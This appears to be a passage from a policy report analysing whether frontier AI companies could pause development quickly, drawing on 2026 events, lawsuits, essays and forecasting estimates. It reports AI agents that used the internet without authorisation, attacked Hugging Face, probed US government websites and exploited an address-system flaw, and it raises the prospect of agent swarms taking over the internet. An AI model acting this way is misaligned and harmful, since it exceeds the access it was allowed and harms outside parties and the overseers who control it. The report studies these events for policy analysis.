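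| Decide and act | Anthropic withheld the model before announcing it | Same day as the alert, 6 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended |
| Keep the measure in place | Rivals had similar models after one to five months | Largest planned training run still on hold 38 days after the alert |

Once the July response started, OpenAI needed less than a day to decide and act, and two days at most to warn the victim. But the response came late, because detection took longer than the 44 days between the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet and the attack. If the team that noticed the problem in late May had been able to stop the tests, it could have done so about six weeks before the attack.

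The two cases also differ in what there was to find. In April the danger was an ability, which Anthropic could measure by asking the model to use it. In July OpenAI was measuring the same kind of ability and knew that its models were good at hacking, but it didn't know how they were using that ability. The institutes mainly run tests of what a model can do, which would not have shown this.

A central authority with the power to stop any model would have had no reason to use it on OpenAI before 19 July, because the company's leaders didn't yet know what was wrong. In June the US government had pushed Anthropic to take two models offline within hours, so a lack of power to stop a developer was hardly the main obstacle. An authority could have helped earlier by requiring every company to monitor its internal tests and by sending inspectors to check. A national government could do the same for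 the companies on its territory, without waiting for a world authority.

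## Observed case: attempts to slow development, July to December 2026

OpenAI could stop its own test runs in July without asking anyone, but a general halt would require rival companies to hold back together. The only evidence on whether frontier developers can do that comes from the second half of 2026, when several of their leaders called for a slowdown.

### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

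On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the frontier developers published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. The letter didn't ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement that put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

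Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to start sooner. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents can behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

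1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and check that they comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. By that night, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed to the proposal, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had argued against a slowdown two days earlier. The proposal was fairly mild, since Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting the training of models.

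President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

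### The antitrust lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the leaders' statements of 12 September amounted to an agreement to make slower progress than competition would have produced, leaving subscribers with less for their money.

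American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even if the motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A company that decides on its own to slow down makes no agreement, so the ban does not apply. Companies may also jointly ask the government for regulation, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. A promise such as "we will stop if you do" is legally risky, but it is also the kind that would help most with a general halt.

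The plaintiffs may well lose, since praising a rival's essay on social media falls well short of an agreement. But company lawyers will consider the suit when someone next proposes a call between chief executives.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. He is right about much of the work, since a company can admit evaluators or publish its test results without anyone's permission, but a joint limit on training is different. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

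With guidance, companies would know which conversations regulators consider harmless, but private subscribers could still sue, so guidance would be a weak basis for a joint halt. If the government ordered each company to stop, the companies would not need to agree with one another. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June worked that way, though on disputed legal grounds.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

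*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

The fourth principle would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. The fifth concerns the pace of frontier development as a whole. The government could also block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure. This would fill the largest gap in American AI law, which gives the government no clear power over a model that only its developer uses.

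Amodei therefore gives the Leviathan argument some support, at least within one country, even though such an authority would restrain the company he runs. He still rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Karpf (2026) had raised a similar objection from the opposite side in September, as a supporter of regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he doubted that an industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

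The suspicion is reasonable, and a rich company could probably afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says compliance should not protect a company from being sued, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The waiting period would also delay whichever company had the strongest new model.

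### What the companies did

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of learning from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

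OpenAI stopped training twice, both times because of its own agents. After the July attack it kept its largest planned training run on hold for at least 38 days. In September it announced a second stop, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Experimental models had used a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. By then OpenAI had tightened security and cut off internet access for frontier training, as it explained later that month in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

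Two rival companies each held something back, at some cost and with no guarantee that anyone else would, which is more restraint than Hobbes would have expected. But each acted alone, decided for itself when to resume, and did not make its restraint conditional on the other's. Other developers may have slowed down without saying so, since a company has little reason to tell competitors that it has fallen behind schedule.

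### Why six weeks buys two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group used a model of the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which then produces better systems. The forecasters use it to estimate how much later AI would reach a given level of ability if a company or government adopted a particular measure.

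Two to three days is only 5–7% of a 42-day delay, mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run and not its research. Staff can keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use them. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Amodei's essay calls the same delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both descriptions could be accurate, since Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race and Lifland is measuring how much everyone else gains from it. A company is unlikely to delay often if doing so sets it back a lot and the public benefit is tiny.

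The waiting period has a larger effect in these models because it acts directly on the loop, and the company has to wait again with every new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
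|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months later, for 60–90 days | 126 days later |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's. Lifland assumes that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress and, for the figures for 60 to 90 days, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even then the gains are modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate us from the dangerous level, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days at most.

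All these figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. His group also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so low estimates for milder measures support its position. But the reasoning behind the estimates doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If research continues while one training run is delayed, dangerous capabilities are delayed by less time than the run is, but delays that recur with every new model add up.

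### If the leading companies stopped together

Suppose that Anthropic had stopped all its research. The world would still meet the dangerous capability as soon as any developer reached it. If developer $i$ would get there on day $t_i$ and stops completely for $p_i$ days, the first arrival is

$$T = \min_i\,(t_i + p_i)$$

In an invented example, four American companies reach the capability on days 200, 230, 250 and 270, and the nearest Chinese developer reaches it on day 440.

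| Who stops | For how long | First arrival | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 90 days | Day 230 | 30 days |
| The first three | 90 days | Day 270 | 70 days |
| All four | 90 days | Day 290 | 90 days |
| All four | 365 days | Day 440 | 240 days |

A 90-day pause by the leader alone gains only 30 days, because the second company still reaches the same capability on schedule. If all four companies join the agreement, every day of the pause is a day gained until the Chinese developer catches up. Pausing beyond that point gains no more time.

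Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause by the leading American companies could therefore gain roughly that much time at most, though in September he hoped for an extra year or two. The size of this lead explains much of his disagreement with Lifland, who thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an international deal. Lifland would pause first to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly if the talks failed. Amodei would rather maintain a long lead by restricting chip exports. The lead may be shorter than he says, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat American models on some benchmarks in July.

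An American pause might also slow Chinese developers a little. If American companies released nothing new, others would have no newer American models to copy through distillation. According to Willison (2026), Amodei has called for a crackdown on this copying, so he evidently thinks it matters.

Open-weight models make a pause harder, because outsiders can keep improving them while it lasts. In late July, shortly before the employees' letter, a different group published a letter defending such models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic, which didn't sign it, replied that it had never advocated banning them. As published models become more capable, a halt has to include more developers. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them stop falls from 53% with six developers to 35% with ten.

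### Could the same companies stop within days?

Anthropic announced its delay 79 days after calling for a slowdown, more than five times the two weeks in the earlier example. This is poor evidence about how an emergency would go, because nobody was working to a deadline. Amodei was warning of a danger 6 to 12 months away, and his rivals could agree with him without giving anything up. If one of the companies had just found that its model could break into hospital networks, the others would have had a specific danger to respond to and would probably have talked with much more urgency. But the influenza researchers who jointly paused their H5N1 work were responding to two specific experiments, and they still took about four months to start the pause.

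The agreement of 12 September is equally weak evidence that they would stop. It took less than a day, but the leaders only had to say yes.

The obstacles from that autumn would remain in an emergency. Companies would hesitate to exchange promises for fear of another lawsuit, and the president had refused to slow the industry. Governments could report incidents over the direct line to Beijing, but this would not commit anyone to stop. Each obstacle takes months to remove, so governments and companies would have to deal with them beforehand.

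Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that could matter most in the first days after a jump in capability. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry. Evaluators inside a company could learn of an alarming test result the day it appeared, and could later confirm that the company had stopped development. If every American developer had them, each could check that its rivals were holding back without first negotiating inspections. The Chinese government would probably want its own evaluators before it trusted these checks.
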